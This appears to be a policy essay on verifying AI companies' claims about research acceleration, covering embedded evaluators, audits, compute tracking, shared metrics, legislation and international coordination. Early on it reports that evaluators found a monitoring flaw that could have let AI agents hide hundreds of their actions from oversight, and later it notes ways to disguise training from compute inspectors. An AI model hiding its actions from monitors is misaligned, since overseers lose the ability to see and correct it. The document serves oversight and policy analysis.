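METR and Redwood Research piloted embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked on site with an OpenAI-issued device and could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

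In the pilot, two people found serious problems in three weeks, but they were examining how OpenAI monitors its agents. Measuring research speed takes much longer. METR needed about 11 weeks of data and interviews to estimate it for Anthropic, and the estimate was still a wide range.

Evaluators also need the right to say what they found. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it had removed, so readers can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR had better terms at Anthropic. It could report that the company had redacted evidence, describe the gaps, and say whether its conclusions depended on what was missing, which tells readers roughly how much to trust the study. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

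Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. METR comes closer, since it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and model time that the companies provide. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, and acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

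Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. To measure research speed, evaluators would have to learn the companies' most important secrets. A government body could reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to hold security clearances and barring them from joining a rival for some years afterwards.

#### Outside audits

An audit costs less and is less intrusive than an embedded evaluation because the auditor starts from a claim the company has made and checks whether the evidence supports it. METR's May review, an example of such an audit, exposed a weak argument in the February report but didn't replace Anthropic's conclusion with an independent measurement.

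Audits work best if the company has to make a precise claim. An auditor can test the claim that acceleration is below a factor of two, by a stated method and against a stated baseline, but has little to check if the company says only that AI has made research "significantly faster".

#### Tracking computing power

Outsiders can count chips much more easily than ideas. IFP describes several techniques for checking what chips are doing:

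- Meters record how much power a data centre draws. Training causes large, coordinated peaks, whereas serving customers usually takes less power and takes it more evenly.
- Secure hardware in the chips reports facts about the code they run.
- Inspectors re-run a small random sample of jobs to see whether they match what the company declared.
- A trusted AI system reads confidential records, answers one question, such as whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

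If a company has misdescribed 1% of its computing jobs, inspectors who re-run 300 of them at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This works only for jobs the company has declared, so to find undeclared ones, inspectors have to account for every chip. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the records account for 92% of their use. The remaining 8%, equivalent to 8,000 chips, could do 10²⁵ operations in about 36 days. That is the level at which the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill applies.

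None of these techniques is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. An operator could also disguise training as ordinary use, at some cost. A deeper problem is that a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is writing training data for its successor or answering customers. IFP's plan would encourage companies to move chips from research to customers, but meters could miss a false claim to have done so. IFP itself suspects that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only for safety purposes may be impossible to verify even in principle. The safety exemption in Amodei's waiting period raises the same difficulty.

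Even perfect records of computing power wouldn't show how fast research is moving. If better algorithms tripled what a company got from each chip, the records would show no change. Tracking is most useful for finding hidden work and enforcing limits on computing power.

#### Shared measurements

OpenAI published its research data in September partly to help the field develop "shared standards of measurement". Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called on governments to agree on conditions for slowing or stopping and on how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The idea builds on OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which compared safety standards agreed between companies to building codes.

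A shared method could settle which tests to use, which past period to compare against and how to treat unreleased models before anyone knew the result. This would remove some of the choices that let a company lower its multiple. But most of what OpenAI published in September measures activity rather than progress. Perplexity would be easier to standardise, but it measures the level a model has reached, so it would take a series of scores over time to show the speed of progress.

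Agreeing on a method is probably the easiest improvement to make, because it needs no new technology and reveals few secrets. It would make the work of evaluators and auditors much more useful, but it can't replace them, since a company can report selective data in a standard form.

### Voluntary promises and the law

In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to using independent external auditors. The commitment is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders may see, which risks they may investigate and what the public learns. An auditor could fulfil the accord without looking at research speed. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation and, unlike an invited evaluator, can compel companies to hand over documents.

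States have moved faster than Congress. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). That month, OpenAI endorsed two California bills relevant to verification, which the legislature had already passed and sent to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. The bills would help establish who is qualified to check a company, but by Lehane's description neither would require anyone to measure a speed-up in AI research.

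OpenAI now wants mandatory national rules, and Amodei's November proposal would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Legal force matters most for evaluators' access, because without it a company that expected an embarrassing result could choose not to invite them. METR's study took place because Anthropic wanted it. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says the company began arranging the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

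### Why no one wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. The signatories reason the same way about countries. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no single company or country can slow things down alone.

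This is a strong objection to a slowdown by one company, and a fairly strong one to a slowdown by one country. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If American companies halved their pace for six months and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would shrink to about five months. Losing three months may be acceptable in exchange for an important safety advance, but the United States could do it only once or twice. IFP would first lengthen the lead by much the same means as Amodei proposes, and thinks it could grow to more than two years in the best case.

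The objection is much weaker against building the means of verification, because these would let rivals slow down together. But verification has to be quick. If several companies agree to keep to the ordinary pace and one secretly works three times as fast, it gains two months of progress on the others for every month it goes undetected. If a check took 11 weeks, as METR's research at Anthropic did even with the company's cooperation, the cheating company would be about five months ahead by the end. An agreement between rivals would therefore need continuous monitoring, with long studies reserved for disputed cases.

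Today, countries could verify a slowdown only through large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres, so IFP warns that without better technology, slowing AI could in practice mean stopping it. IFP proposes using the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September to discuss guidelines for automated research and which verification methods each side would accept. The two governments have a modest starting point in the safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024. IFP also proposes that intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres, as they already do for nuclear material. The agencies could find a large data centre from satellite images and chip shipments, but they would miss a better algorithm running in a known one.
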